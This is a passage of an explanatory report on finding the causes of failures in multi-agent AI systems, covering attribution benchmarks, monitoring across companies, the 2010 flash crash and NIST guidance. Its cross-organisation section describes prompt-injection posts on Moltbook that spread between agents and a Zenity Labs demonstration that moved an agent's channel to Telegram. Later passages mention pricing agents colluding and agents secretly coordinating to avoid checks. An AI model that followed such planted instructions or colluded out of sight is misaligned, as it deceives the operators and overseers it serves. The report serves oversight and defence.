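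Methods published in 2026 do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and has a model choose the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in a similar way and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead filters out irrelevant details before a model reads the log.

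| Method | Who&When runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple methods with GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues | All, with both kinds of system weighted equally | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving with GLM-5.2, tested by Deng and colleagues | All | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| Dependency map with GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Filtered log, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | All | 72.3% | 50.0% |
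| Error tracing with GPT-4o, Liao and colleagues | Hand-built system, up to 130 steps | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Error tracing with GPT-4o, Liao and colleagues | Automatically built systems, up to 10 steps | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Some of the improvement comes from newer models, since even the simple halving method found 31.5% of steps with GLM-5.2. The dependency map accounts for most of the rest. But newer models don't always help. Liao and colleagues got better results with GPT-4o than with three newer ones.

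The last two rows show how much harder long runs are. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many of a small model's guesses on the hand-built system were more than 30 steps from the labelled step.

Reading the whole log at once may be enough if an investigator only needs to find the right part of it. With GLM-5.2, this method came within three steps of the labelled step in 68.5% of runs, compared with 71.7% for the dependency map. An investigator could use the simpler method to choose a few neighbouring steps and then replay each of them.

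Deng and colleagues report higher scores on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, with the right step identified in 80.3% of 300 text runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers created the dataset's 12,326 failures by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. This gives the labels a firmer basis than expert opinion, but an inserted error can stand out. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the dataset that let predictors match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps. Accuracy is therefore likely to be lower on natural failures.

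Automated attribution is more useful for analysing many failures together than for explaining a single one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the hand-built system, all three simple methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they got many individual cases wrong. Such methods can help a team decide which agent to improve first, but they aren't reliable enough to blame an agent for a particular loss.

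### When the record is incomplete

Sometimes the log lacks the information needed to identify the cause. The Who&When dataset records what the agents produced but often not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this made reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the failures in the dataset. Some of the low scores on it may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than poor reasoning.

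Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with full records. A model given the full record identified the agent responsible in 66% of cases and the step responsible in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The drop was proportionally larger for steps, presumably because an agent's general role is often clear from its outputs alone.

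Rerunning the system helped only a little more, raising accuracy in identifying the responsible step from 30.3% to 33.3%. A rerun can test a candidate step, but the model first has to propose the right one. All these figures come from tests in which the model had the correct answer to the failed task, which an investigator often won't have. If the record leaves two explanations open and the system cannot be replayed, investigators can only conclude that the cause is undetermined.

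### When the decisive step is hard to identify

People can disagree about what caused an outcome even when the record is complete. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. Chen and colleagues collected fuller records and measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

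Some disagreements about which agent caused a failure come from different definitions of the cause, and they can arise even when investigators agree on everything that happened. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts misses it. Zhang and colleagues would choose the invention, because it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would choose the missed check, because the task could still have been saved until then.

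Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define a decisive step more strictly, as one that makes the goal impossible to reach. In simulated customer service, replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up or passed the customer to a person while the task was still possible. By convention, the label in these cases goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end.

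This convention makes some attribution scores look impressive. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, this rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind instead of the method's raw accuracy.

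When the goal is to fix the system, it may be better to list every step whose correction lets the task succeed, along with the size of the effect. In the Sydney booking, either a fuller handoff or a question from the booking agent would have worked, so the organisation could make whichever change is easier, or both.

### When no single step is decisive

Harm can also come from a combination of reasonable actions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. When five agents each request 8 units from the 20-unit shared server described earlier, removing any one of them still leaves requests for 32 units, so correcting a single agent in a replay would not prevent the overload.

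The simplest case of shared causation has two agents. Suppose purchasing agents A and B share an account with $10,000 in it, and each may spend up to $6,000. Both check the balance at the same moment, see enough money and order goods for $6,000, which overdraws the account by $2,000. The account could have covered either order alone, so removing either one would have prevented the overdraft. A rule that picks the earliest decisive step would assign the blame to whichever order arrived first, perhaps by a fraction of a second.

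The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the outcome between the agents instead. Each agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. Whichever of A and B joins first adds no harm, and the other then adds all of it, so each agent's average is (0 + 1) / 2, or one half.

An investigator cannot tell from that number, for example, whether removing one agent would help. If the account had held only $5,000, either order alone would have overdrawn it. Counting any overdraft as the same harm, whatever its size, whichever agent joined first would then have added all the harm, and each would again get one half. But removing only one of them would no longer prevent the overdraft. An investigator should therefore report what happens under each combination of agents as well as the shares.

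With real agents, the outcomes would usually be failure rates from repeated replays. Here is an invented example:

| Agents that place orders | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| A only | 3% |
| B only | 5% |
| Both | 40% |

A adds 1 percentage point if it joins first and 35 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. B adds 3 or 37, for a value of 20. The two values sum to the full increase of 38 points. But each agent alone adds only 1 or 3 points, so the other 34 appear only when both act. A manager who saw only the Shapley values might try to improve each agent separately, when the problem is how they use the account together.

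The shares also depend on which participants the investigator includes. In the original case, the payment software accepted the second order without checking the balance again. If the investigator counts that missing check as a third participant, and all three are necessary for the overdraft, each gets one third, even though nothing about the agents has changed. The investigator also has to decide what an agent would have done instead, since a smaller order may have a different effect from no order.

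Responsibility depends on other facts, such as what each agent had permission to do, what its operator could have foreseen and who had a duty to prevent the harm. If A followed its limit and B had instructions to wait for confirmation, their equal shares would not make their operators equally responsible. The shares also don't show which remedy is best. Here it would probably be to reserve money in the account before confirming an order.

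The number of runs this calculation needs doubles with each added agent. Ten agents have 1,024 possible combinations, so replaying each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs. Sampling some of the joining orders gives an estimate with fewer runs. Canale and Soulis mention Causal Agent Replay, a method that uses Shapley values to divide credit between interacting steps, but its validation used only synthetic models.

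### Using language models as judges

Language models do much of the reading in this work. They label failures, propose decisive steps and sometimes judge corrections. For "counterfactual verification" in the method by Liao and colleagues, a model judges whether a correction would have succeeded, without replaying the run. This takes fewer resources than a replay, but a plausible account of what would have happened is weaker evidence than running the agents.

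Judges can also disagree when they have the same information. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final responses and correct answers, and the models disagreed about why runs had failed. In a test by Naagarajan and Streif, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters labelled 99% of customer service runs as failures, and the probabilities it stated separated good runs from bad ones no better than chance. Their test used a single prompt and a fairly small model, so stronger judges may do better.

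Models tend to share errors, so a panel of judges is less independent than its size suggests. Agreement among the judges still has some value. In tests by Canale and Soulis, corrections at the step most other models chose raised success by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for corrections elsewhere. But agreement with other models is a poor measure of a judge's quality. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of cases, yet ranked eighth at repairing failures.

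Checking a judge against people is difficult. In the *MASIF* study, Huang and colleagues asked two people to review 73 errors that a judge had flagged, and both accepted 64 of them. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, although people who have already seen a judge's answer may be inclined to accept it. The reviewers also found 21 errors that the judge had missed. Only five of these were found by both reviewers independently, so the judge could have missed considerably more.

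To check the judge more fairly, people should reconstruct what happened before they see its answer. The sample should include successful runs and those in which the judge found nothing, because reviewing only flagged errors cannot show what the judge missed. Two people should read each trace, because their agreement shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. At the pace of the Who&When experts, two readings of 50 traces would take about 46 hours. When people and the judge identify different steps as the cause, the investigator can replay the task with each step corrected in turn and compare the failure rates.

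## Detecting interactions that cross organisational boundaries

When agents at different companies interact, each company can usually log only what its own agent received and did. It can't read the other company's logs, inspect the other agent's instructions, or restore both agents to an earlier state and rerun a failed task. Most of the methods described so far depend on someone being able to do these things.

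Reid and colleagues use Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, to illustrate the problem. An attacker writes a post containing instructions for any agent that reads it. Some agents follow the instructions, and some pass them on to agents at partner companies. One company then sees an unexpected call to an outside service, another sees its agent follow an unfamiliar account, and a third receives an oddly worded request from a supplier's agent. Each is a small anomaly that a busy engineer might reasonably ignore. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 such attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. Anyone who could see every post would notice the duplicates, but a company whose agent had read only one would not.

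A company may not know there is another log to ask for. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, point out that nobody can yet verify whether an agent is dealing with a person or with another agent. They also say that agents controlled by separate organisations and pursuing different goals are a harder case than agents working towards a common goal.

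### Combining partial views

Companies can combine what they see in several ways, each of which needs somebody different to act.

| Arrangement | Who must act | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform monitoring | The operator of a marketplace or other shared service | Patterns across participants, such as prices that move together | Agents' reasoning, and anything that happens off the platform |
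| Joint tests under a contract | Every participant, and a host for the tests | Failures that appear only when the real agents meet | Agents that join or change afterwards |
| Shared message formats | Whoever sets the rules, and every developer who follows them | Missing fields and conflicting terms | Different meanings for the same field |
| Pooled statistics | Several companies, and somebody to add up their figures | Small changes that many companies share | Which agent was responsible, and anything nobody counts |
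| Incident reports | The company that found the failure | A known problem that others can look for | Failures that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet |

A platform operator sees more of the agents' interactions than any other party. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace look for synchronised price changes and for bids that reinforce one another, and automatically suspend the agents involved. The marketplace would keep the exact triggers secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them. Because collusion raises sellers' profits, they may have little reason to help, so the platform's terms would have to require them to share their monitoring data. The operator may not be neutral either, since a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale can gain from higher prices.

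Agents can also communicate outside the platform. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent accept an attacker's messages over Telegram, a chat service. If this happened on a marketplace, the operator would see the conversation stop but not where it continued.

Joint tests, in which organisations test their agents together, come closest to the system-level tests that a single company can run. An essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argues that AI laboratories had no framework that required or enabled them to run such tests. It proposes neutral test environments that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union would help coordinate. Reid and colleagues note that several groups are now developing such environments. Participants don't have to hand over their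 agents, because each agent can run on its owner's computers and connect to the test through its usual interface. But the testers would then see what an agent did and not why. A participant could also enter a more careful agent than the one it deploys, so the contract should require participants to test the version they deploy and to retest after major changes.

Shared formats make it possible to compare the two sides' records, but the two sides can still mean different things by the same field. For example, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent might both record a deadline of Friday, when the buyer means that the goods must arrive by Friday and the supplier means that they must leave the supplier's warehouse by then. A program comparing the logs would find no conflict. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing on definitions and having both agents restate the terms before they commit. The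 restatement would have to be specific, such as "at the buyer's warehouse by 5 p.m. on Friday", because two agents that only repeated the word "deadline" would still appear to agree.

Pooled statistics can reveal a change too small for any one company to notice, just as the average of twenty agents did in the earlier monitoring example. If 50 companies each see about four unexplained calls to outside services a day, and an attack adds two at each, the total rises from about 200 to about 300. That is an increase of seven standard deviations if the calls are independent. A model update at a shared supplier could have the same effect, so the companies would still need to examine some of the calls to find the cause.

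In a 2025 trial organised by Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks, 13 banks worked together to improve fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Reid and colleagues take this as a sign that companies are willing to cooperate in this way. However, banks already agree fairly well on what counts as fraud, while companies monitoring interactions between AI agents would first have to agree on which behaviour to count.

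Incident reports are most useful when they include details that other companies can search for in their own logs, such as the text of an instruction that misled an agent. Collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor record harms only after they become public. Reid and colleagues point out that no one collects the subtler failures that companies find internally, and that companies worried about their reputations are unlikely to volunteer them. The number of published reports is therefore a poor measure of how common these failures are.

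### Where no operator sits in the middle

Platform monitoring works because the participants' messages pass through one operator, who can set conditions for taking part. On the open internet, two agents can connect directly or through any service they choose. Network providers carry the traffic, but encryption usually hides its content. No one has a list of the agents or can make all their owners keep logs. According to Reid and colleagues, the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents in open environments doesn't exist.

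Even a complete record of public activity would be hard to interpret, because one party can operate under many names. In a Sybil attack, an agent registers several identities and has them vouch for one another. If they all praised a supplier, a monitor would see what looked like many independent agents, though one agent controlled them all. Such identities would also distort pooled statistics if anyone could contribute to them. Proposals to tie agents to accountable owners would help, but only with agents whose owners take part.

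Some operators can see part of the interactions between different organisations' agents. The operator of a payment network can see purchases, even if it can't see the negotiations that led to them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. The operator of a popular online tool can see which agents call it and can withdraw a harmful version. These operators could detect a sudden rush of identical purchases or calls, but not an exchange that never used their services. A company dealing with unknown agents therefore has to rely mainly on its own records and on limits to what its agent may do.

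### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets are the best-documented precedent, since automated traders at many firms have affected one another there for years. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* is the official account of the most famous case. Staff of two US regulators published it that September: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

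Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

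High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If rapid resale doubled the volume to 20,000, the program would aim to sell about 1,800, even with no new buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

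The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits this with bringing buyers back. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and began to recover soon afterwards.

A second crisis then occurred in individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but with so many gone at once, there were almost no buyers for some sell orders. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, some at a cent and some at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. One of the report's lessons is that many firms withdrawing at the same time can cause a crisis,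 even though a single firm's withdrawal may not matter much.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares, but orders still went to other venues. CME Group reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell to one cent on another venue more than two minutes after trading in the E-Mini had paused. CME Group had an interest in showing that its own pause had worked better, but the trade is not in dispute.

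SIPRI puts the cost of the crash at about $1 trillion, but most of that loss lasted only minutes. The main indices were already down more than 4% before the plunge and ended the day down about 3%.

### What regulators built afterwards

Investigators could study the E-Mini closely because it traded on only one exchange. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records that identified the accounts on both sides of every trade. It found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change when prices fell. A monitor that checked each of these traders for a change in strategy might therefore have found nothing, although the surge in volume would have been obvious. Even with these records, researchers disagreed about how the fund's program had placed its orders.

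Shares were harder to study because they traded on many venues with separate records. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012) quotes Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, as saying that dozens of specialists needed four months to analyse a few hours of trading. The venues' records used different formats and often didn't identify the customer, so investigators could not tell whether two sets of orders came from the same customer.

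Regulators responded with trading halts for any share whose price moved too far. The SEC's chair told Congress within weeks of the crash that the agency was working on the halts with the exchanges, and the first took effect that June. Regulators also introduced the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database meant to follow every order in US shares and options from the customer to the final trade.

The SEC proposed the database 20 days after the crash and adopted the rule requiring it in July 2012. It approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016, and brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

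The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which adopted the rule, explains several compromises that would also matter for AI agents. The SEC had proposed that firms report in real time, but the final rule gave them until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The database can therefore help investigators explain a crash, but stopping one is left to trading halts. The SEC also dropped the requirement that each order carry a single identifier throughout its life, and instead required that the database be able to link the records afterwards. For example, the sender and receiver at each handoff can record the same number, so that an investigator can follow the order one step at a time. Companies that can't agree on a common trace identifier for their agents could do the same.

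The SEC first estimated that the database would cost about $4 billion to build and launch, mainly because it assumed that the industry would have to build a real-time system from scratch. In 2012, it said that the looser requirements might make this estimate obsolete. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) reports that the database had come to cost $250 million a year.

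Who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail is still in dispute. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan that the SEC had approved in 2023. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the court left the database in place. According to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025), one of the court's main objections was that the exchanges could pass all their costs on to brokers while keeping control. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade association then challenged the replacement plan. SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the same court had to decide whether to block the fees until it ruled.

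More than sixteen years after the crash, the database's ownership and funding are still unsettled. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, and to fund it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA, which represents the securities industry, supports the change.

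### How far the comparison goes

The crash resembles what could happen among AI agents. The programs belonged to different firms, they affected one another mainly through prices and volumes, and no single firm's records would have explained the outcome. The firms' separate safeguards also made matters worse when they all acted at once. Reid and colleagues recommend limits that stop an agent when it acts too fast or uses too much. These limits make sense for a single company, but joint tests should include a case in which every company's agents stop at the same moment.

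Markets were much easier to monitor than most groups of agents would be. Brokers have to register before they can trade, and the SEC can punish those that don't report. The audit trail rule also requires firms to synchronise their clocks with NIST time, which helps establish the order of events in a crisis that lasts for minutes. Companies that run AI agents generally have no such obligation.

Traders' actions are also simpler to record than those of AI agents. A trader can place, change or cancel an order, and each action fits into a few fields. An AI agent can send a message in ordinary language, edit a file or start another agent, and whether two such actions are similar is partly a matter of judgement. A database of agents' actions might therefore cost more than the audit trail and still be harder to search.

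Halts may not transfer well either. A five-second pause in futures trading does little harm, and exchanges can cancel absurd trades. Pausing agents that manage an electricity grid or a hospital's supplies could be harmful, and no one can take back an email that has revealed a patient's illness. An organisation would have to decide in advance which tasks can safely stop and who takes over the rest.

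### Privacy and trade secrets

Some critics also objected to collecting the audit trail's data at all. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, calls the trail "one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector" in *Victory for liberty*. Most of the people whose trades it records have done nothing wrong, and a single database of everyone's trades is an attractive target for thieves. Logs of AI agents could be even more sensitive, since people give agents their medical records, travel plans and private messages.

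Companies have their own reasons not to share logs. If a supplier learned from a log that a buyer's agent could spend up to $20,000, it would have little reason to accept $15,000. Sharing can also harm customers. If rival sellers exchanged current prices to check for collusion, they might find it easier to collude, and competition law may forbid the exchange.

Cryptography can meet some of these objections. Suppose companies A, B and C have counted 6, 5 and 7 suspicious messages and want to know only the total. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for A and B, 13 for A and C, and 25 for B and C, the calculation is:

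| Company | Calculation | Figure it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 40 + 13 | 59 |
| B | 5 − 40 + 25 | −10 |
| C | 7 − 13 − 25 | −31 |
| Total | | 18 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is correct, but whoever adds up the figures doesn't learn any company's count. Real systems use much larger random numbers. The method doesn't prevent a company from reporting a false count. It also needs enough participants, because with only two, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

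Investigators also need a way to check full records when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company keep its own logs and sign them cryptographically. It could then give the others a short fingerprint of each day's log, which would reveal nothing about the contents. If a dispute arose, the company would show the relevant part of the log to an investigator, who could check that it matched the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since that day, but not that the log was true when it was written. For simpler questions, an agent can prove a single fact, such as that its owner has enough money for a purchase, without revealing the bank balance.

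Contracts and laws have to provide the protections that cryptography can't. They can put a neutral body in charge of the data, limit its use to safety investigations, set a date for deleting it and penalise misuse. For price data, they can require a delay and let competitors see only totals. The SEC's rule required the exchanges to adopt extra safeguards for confidential data, and to state the error rates they expected and how they would correct mistakes. These safeguards don't address objections to collecting the data at all. Those objections are stronger against a permanent record of everything than against a few counts, which is a good reason to start with counts and ask for full records only after an incident.

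### Agents that different states deploy

Contracts and shared platforms are least likely to help when the agents belong to rival governments. SIPRI describes a scenario in which one state uses an agent to break into computer networks and another uses one to defend them. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks succeed more often, while the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than only blocking attacks. The exchange escalates into cyberattacks with consequences outside the networks, although neither government chose to escalate.

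The scenario is a thought experiment, so it doesn't indicate how likely such a spiral is, but it does show why one would be hard to detect. Each state would see only the attacks it received and its own agent's replies, because secrecy would prevent the two from comparing logs. Neither could easily tell whether the other side's commanders had ordered an escalation or its agent had drifted into one, and a deliberate attack may call for a different response from an accident.

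SIPRI recommends human oversight, rules for managing escalation and international norms for how agents should treat one another. A state can do part of this alone. It can track how strongly its agent responds to each attack, to see whether the responses are growing, and require a person to approve any response above a set strength. It can also test the agent against a simulated opponent that strikes back. Communication between the governments would be of limited help. If one said that its agent had acted without orders, the other would have reason to doubt it, since a government that had ordered the attack could say the same.

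## What NIST has published and what it leaves out

NIST published a good deal about AI agents in 2026, but most of it covers related subjects, such as managing risk, monitoring a single deployed system, identifying agents and resisting attacks. Little of it explains how to detect or interpret the effect of one AI system on another. The closest it comes to a working measurement is probably a set of probes, but these check an agent's claims against its source documents rather than comparing agents with one another.

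### The risk management framework

Much of NIST's work on AI builds on its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It describes results that an organisation should achieve but lets the organisation choose its tests. A company could follow it whether it tests each agent alone or tests the assembled system.

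On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, a draft successor to its 2023 framework, for public comment. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the core recommendations and is meant to be easier to use. This doesn't suggest a move towards specific test methods.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". As gHale explains, the US administration is trying to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with it. The new title therefore doesn't mean that the framework covers only systems more capable than people. By October 2026, CAISI had also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

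### Guidance written with attackers in mind

Several other NIST documents deal with security. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reviewed them in a letter to CAISI and found that they all assume harm comes from an outside attacker or from a person who deliberately misuses the system.

| NIST document | Subject | What it leaves out, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacks on AI systems | Failures that come from design flaws |
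| AI 800-1 (2025 draft) | Misuse of powerful models | Accidental harm to public safety |
| AI 600-1 (2024) | Risks of generative AI | Misaligned or badly specified goals, which the first draft included |
| SP 800-218A (2024) | Secure development of AI models | Deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61 (2025) | Responding to cyber incidents | Incidents without an attacker, since all seven of its examples have one |

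Anthropic considers each of these limits reasonable on its own, but together they exclude cases where an agent does harm while staying within its permissions and nobody has attacked or misused it. Anthropic's examples involve single agents, such as one that works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters it has permission to read. The limits also exclude similar cases involving groups of agents. In the Sydney booking, for example, nobody attacked or misused either agent, and the booking agent had permission to buy the ticket.

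NIST has since begun to fill this gap. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and so break the limits that the operator set on the task or on human oversight. If an attacker's hidden instructions caused the action, it counts as instructed, and the event is primarily a different kind of incident.

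This definition covers agents that disobey their owners, alone or in groups, such as agents that secretly coordinate to avoid a check. It does not cover harm that emerges when each agent does what its owner set it up to do, as the two booksellers' programs did.

The practices also advise operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, so that the agents can't coordinate without authorisation. This is sensible prevention, but harmful interactions can happen over intended channels too. In the AI Village, belief in a nonexistent mailing list spread through messages and a file, both of which the agents were allowed to use.

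NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people. It lists three areas for future work: an update to SP 800-61, monitoring and evidence collection, and a clearer division of responsibility between model developers, deployers and users. That division would also have to specify two deployers' responsibilities to each other when their agents interact.

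NIST (2026) has also drafted a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks, now focused on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December 2026. A common vocabulary would help two companies recognise that they had suffered the same attack. The taxonomy is less useful for accidents, because they have no attacker whose goals and methods there are to classify.

### Six kinds of monitoring

The NIST document closest to the subject is AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which CAISI published in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people who took part through NIST's AI Consortium.

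Rao and colleagues sorted what they read and heard into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table adds invented examples of how an interaction between agents might appear in each category.

| Category | Main question | How an interaction might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct bookings fall after a new agent joins |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | A queue slows because agents keep retrying |
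| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | A manager can't tell which agent supplied a figure |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | A malicious instruction passes from agent to agent |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Pricing agents settle on high prices |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Many firms' agents reject the same kind of applicant |

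None of the six categories covers the effects of AI systems on one another. Each symptom in the last column could also have an ordinary cause, and a monitoring team using these categories would have no reason to look for the cause in another agent. A team responsible for consistent service might respond to the slow queue by buying more computing power, which the retrying agents could then use up.

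Rao and colleagues list a lack of research on feedback loops between people and AI systems among the gaps in human-factors monitoring, but they include no corresponding entry for feedback loops between AI systems.

### What the scope of AI 800-4 excludes

Rao and colleagues consider only an AI system and its "immediate interacting components" to keep the task manageable. They leave out indicators of how society is changing, broad economic trends and the spread of AI models.

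Suppose an insurer's agent sorts claims and passes them to a second agent for assessment. To the first agent, the second is an immediate component, so it falls within the scope. A third agent that pays out on the assessment is a step further away, and the wording leaves unclear whether it counts. Pricing agents at rival firms, which affect one another only through the market, almost certainly fall outside the scope. Two firms' agents that make the same mistake because they run on the same model almost certainly fall outside it too, since they don't interact.

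The limit is sensible for a first survey because a company can monitor its own system but not a whole market. However, it makes AI 800-4 most useful where one organisation governs all the agents, which is already the easiest case to investigate.

### Missing standards, scattered logs and agent identifiers

Many of the problems that Rao and colleagues record would also make interactions between AI systems harder to detect. Workshop participants said they had no standards to judge their monitoring against, and it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. They asked for baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review. One participant wanted a common layer that would let the same monitoring work across different providers' systems.

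Such a layer is hard to build because useful measurements depend on the task. A count of wrong airports suits a travel agent but not a claims assessor. One paper that Rao and colleagues cite suggests that suitable methods may already exist in research that uses different terms. For example, factories used control charts for decades before anyone applied them to groups of AI agents.

The report treats scattered logs as an operational problem. When a system runs on many machines, each part may keep its own records, and somebody has to collect and combine them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. These delays can also make events appear in the wrong order, as can unsynchronized clocks. Trace identifiers solve part of this problem, but the report doesn't recommend a format for the records.

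According to the report, agent identifiers are not yet standardised or mature. One workshop participant asked how to use them to track behaviour unlike anything seen in testing. The papers Rao and colleagues reviewed raise two difficulties. Users can remove watermarks from text an agent wrote, which breaks the link between the text and the agent. An identifier can also expose a user even if it contains no personal information, because an outsider may be able to work out whose agent it was from the times and details in an incident report.

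Rao and colleagues describe their main contribution as documenting such challenges, so AI 800-4 should not be read as a manual. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before Riedl's guessing game and the work on control charts for groups of agents appeared. The workshop quotations come from notes, not recordings. They are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is.

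### The standards initiative, agent identity and overlays

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open protocols that agents can use to communicate, and research on security and identity. CAISI also planned to hold listening sessions, starting in April, on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI.

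The research part mentions interactions between agents, but mainly as something to secure with better authentication. NIST also says it develops security evaluations to inform protocol design and help consumers compare products. These evaluations could one day include tests of how agents affect one another, but the initiative's published plan doesn't specify a method for detecting such effects.

NIST's work on identity is further along. Its Information Technology Laboratory took comments until 2 April 2026 on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation, meaning who an agent is and what it may do. NIST staff then began a series of articles on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for designing identity systems.

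Reliable identities would make logs much easier to interpret, but they would show who took part in an interaction without showing what effect it had. In the Sydney example, even perfect identity records would not show that the booking agent had guessed the departure airport.

NIST has also planned security control overlays for AI, including one each for single agents and multi-agent systems. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to a particular use. Most of these controls prevent harm, for example by restricting access, but some cover audit records, so the multi-agent overlay would be a natural place to require logs of messages between agents and of changes to shared files. Organisations would still need a way to tell whether the logged behaviour was coordinated or coincidental.

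### What the public asked NIST to do

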